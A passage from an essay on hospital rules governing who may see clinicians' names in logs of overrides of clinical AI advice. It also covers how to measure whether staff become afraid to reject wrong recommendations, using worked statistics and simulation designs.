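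4. Sampling (new). Each month, reviewers check random samples of overrides, agreements and patients who got no advice. They judge the advice before they learn what the person did. If they find a seriously unsafe decision, the gatekeeper may ask them to check up to 20 more decisions under the same code. A named person must respond to each software fault within 30 days.
5. Exceptions (borrowed but narrower). The gatekeeper gives a name to a manager only if three reviewers, including one from the person's profession, agree that there is strong evidence of intent to harm, falsification or recklessness, or that the person remains a serious danger after an offer of training. In the case of continuing danger, the manager may require training or restrict the person's duties but may not punish her. A deliberate override is not evidence of recklessness by itself.
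6. Appeal (new). Before a manager learns the name, the person may see the evidence, respond to it and appeal to a panel from outside the department. If patients are in immediate danger, the gatekeeper can arrange supervision while the appeal continues. The panel also hears complaints about misuse of the log and can cancel discipline that relied on it.
7. Retention (borrowed, with longer follow-up). The hospital deletes the link between codes and names after six months unless an appeal is open. It keeps the entries without codes for five years. Patients' records follow the usual legal rules.

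The hospital should tell staff that these rules bind only the hospital and its vendor. A court or licensing board may still be able to get the patient's record.

### Would the rules shield incompetent staff?

A hospital manager could reasonably object that these rules prevent him from finding a dangerous nurse. If the log shows that she keeps dismissing correct sepsis alerts, patients would be safer if he knew.

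The rules restrict only one source of information, the override log. The manager can't search it for people who disagree with the software. He can still investigate a complaint, a colleague's report or a patient's death, and he can read that patient's record when he does. He can also test every nurse's skills.

Searching the log for high override rates would be a poor way to find incompetent staff. Suppose 4 of a hospital's 200 nurses have poor judgment, and the search flags 3 of them along with 10 percent of the others. The manager gets 23 names, 20 of them competent nurses. A real search could be even less accurate, because in the Boston kidney study the most frequent overriders were right about as often as the comparison group.

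The extra check in the sampling rule is fairer because it starts with a decision that reviewers found unsafe, but it would miss some people. Suppose the 200 nurses make 800 overrides a month, of which reviewers sample 60. A nurse with an average number of overrides makes 24 in six months. If half of those are seriously unsafe, there is still about a 39 percent chance that reviewers will see none of them and miss her, unless a complaint or another report draws attention to her.

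This is a real drawback, and a hospital could reduce it by reviewing more cases that involve its most dangerous treatments. It should not give managers the names, because some nurses would then learn to avoid attention, including competent ones who had been catching the software's mistakes.

### Other objections

The separation rule looks weak because managers can already open patients' records. A hospital can't fully prevent this, but it can log each search and have someone outside management check for searches for a particular employee. Staff on small wards are harder to protect, since a reviewer may recognise a colleague from the date and the patient. The review copy could give the minutes since the alert instead of the exact time, and reviewers could come from another ward.

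A gatekeeper chosen by the staff might protect friends, which is a reason to have reviewers judge cases with names removed and decide when an exception applies. The gatekeeper could not then easily hide a case the reviewers had already found unsafe.

Random samples will also miss rare faults. If one recommendation in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a sample of 60 has only about a 6 percent chance of including one. Incident reporting is better for finding such errors, provided somebody notices them. A hospital therefore needs both the log and incident reporting.

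Because three reviewers must agree, a reckless nurse could avoid discipline, but the hospital can still require training or restrict her duties if she remains dangerous. An appeal would take time, but the gatekeeper can have her supervised in the meantime.

Six months may be too short to learn whether a decision was right. In the London screening study, some cancers appeared years after readers had overruled the AI. But reviewers can learn from these outcomes without the reader's name, so the model rule keeps the unnamed entries for five years. The hospital could not coach the reader about a scan from three years ago, but the reader would probably not remember it.

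Managers may object most to the ban on using the log for promotion or pay, because the log would let them reward staff who catch software errors. But if good overrides earn rewards, staff may override more often than they should. A hospital could instead thank a nurse who chooses to let the gatekeeper reveal her name.

### How to test for a chilling effect

A hospital that adopted these rules would still have to find out whether staff felt free to disagree. The overall override rate can't show this, because it also falls when the software improves. In this invented example, the software makes 10,000 recommendations in each period:

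| | Before | Better software | Frightened staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong ones that staff override | 600 (60%) | 300 (60%) | 450 (45%) |
| Correct ones that staff override | 450 (5%) | 475 (5%) | 325 (3.6%) |
| Overall override rate | 10.5% | 7.75% | 7.75% |
| Wrong advice that staff follow | 400 | 200 | 550 |

The override rate falls by the same amount whether the software improves or staff become frightened, but staff follow half as much wrong advice in the first case and considerably more in the second. The hospital should therefore measure how often staff override recommendations it knows were wrong.

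Suppose reviewers identify 200 wrong recommendations from before a change in the access rules and 200 from afterwards. Staff overrode 120 of the earlier ones (60 percent) and 90 of the later ones (45 percent). The fall is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.049

and multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points. The 95 percent interval for the fall therefore runs from roughly 5 to 25 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With only 50 cases in each period, the interval would run from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 34, and the hospital would learn very little.

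This calculation treats the 200 cases as independent, but a few nurses may account for many of them. If each nurse contributes about ten cases and tends to respond similarly, the interval could widen to roughly 2 to 28 points.

Finding 200 wrong recommendations also takes a lot of work. If 10 percent of all recommendations are wrong, reviewers have to check about 2,000. They must choose these at random and judge them without knowing what staff did. If they looked mainly among the overrides, they would miss the cases where staff had been too frightened to object.

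A software fault discovered later can provide known errors with less review work. Suppose a dosing tool used the wrong weight for 200 patients. The hospital can identify every affected recommendation without judging each one, then see which ones staff rejected. Such errors may be easier or harder to spot than ordinary ones, so the hospital should compare them only with similar faults.

### Other reasons for a fall

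The override rate for wrong advice could fall from 60 to 45 percent for reasons other than fear. An update may have removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones. Staff may have become busier, lost practice or come to trust the software too much. The hospital may have hired less experienced nurses or added a screen to the override process. Reviewers may have become stricter about what counts as wrong.

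A comparison group would help with some of these. Suppose the hospital changes who can see names on half of its wards, chosen at random, and the rate falls from 60 to 45 percent there and from 60 to 55 percent on the other wards. The change in access would then account for about 10 of the 15 points. But comparing two falls adds uncertainty. With 200 cases from each group in each period, the interval around that 10-point estimate would run from about −4 to 24 points, and with 800 it would run from about 3 to 17.

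Even a clear difference between wards could reflect embarrassment in front of colleagues instead of fear of discipline. The hospital could learn more by asking staff in confidence what they thought of the advice. If a nurse followed wrong advice because she believed it, the software misled her. If she thought it was wrong but followed it anyway, the interviewer has to ask why, because she may have been afraid, short of time or unable to get a physician's approval.

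### Planted errors

The hospital would find it hard to justify planting wrong recommendations in live care to see who objects, even though this could save reviewers a great deal of work. A frightened or busy nurse might follow the advice before anyone could stop her, and the patient would not have agreed to the risk. Staff who learned about the secret tests would also have good reason to distrust the log.

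Simulations avoid the danger to patients. Lawton and colleagues held mock consultations with actors, using a prototype that only appeared to be AI, and other clinicians later reviewed the transcripts. A hospital could use a similar design to test whether fear makes people follow bad advice. It would tell half of the participants that managers could see their names and the other half that only a gatekeeper could. Both groups would get the same wrong advice and give a private opinion of it before acting. If the first group more often followed advice they privately thought was wrong, the access rule would be the likely reason.

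This still involves some deception, because managers should not receive the names. Participants should know beforehand that the advice may be wrong and that the researchers may withhold some details. An ethics committee should approve the study, and the researchers should explain it fully afterwards. Ratwani said the point of the simulations in which most physicians missed an AI's error was not "aha, physician, we got you!" A hospital that disciplined someone over a planted error would be using the error to catch them out in this way.

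Simulations probably understate fear, since participants don't expect to lose their jobs over a mistake with an actor playing a patient. Errors that occur naturally in real care are better evidence, but the hospital can't just watch them happen. If a reviewer finds that wrong advice is still affecting a patient, she has to warn the treating team immediately, even if that spoils the measurement.
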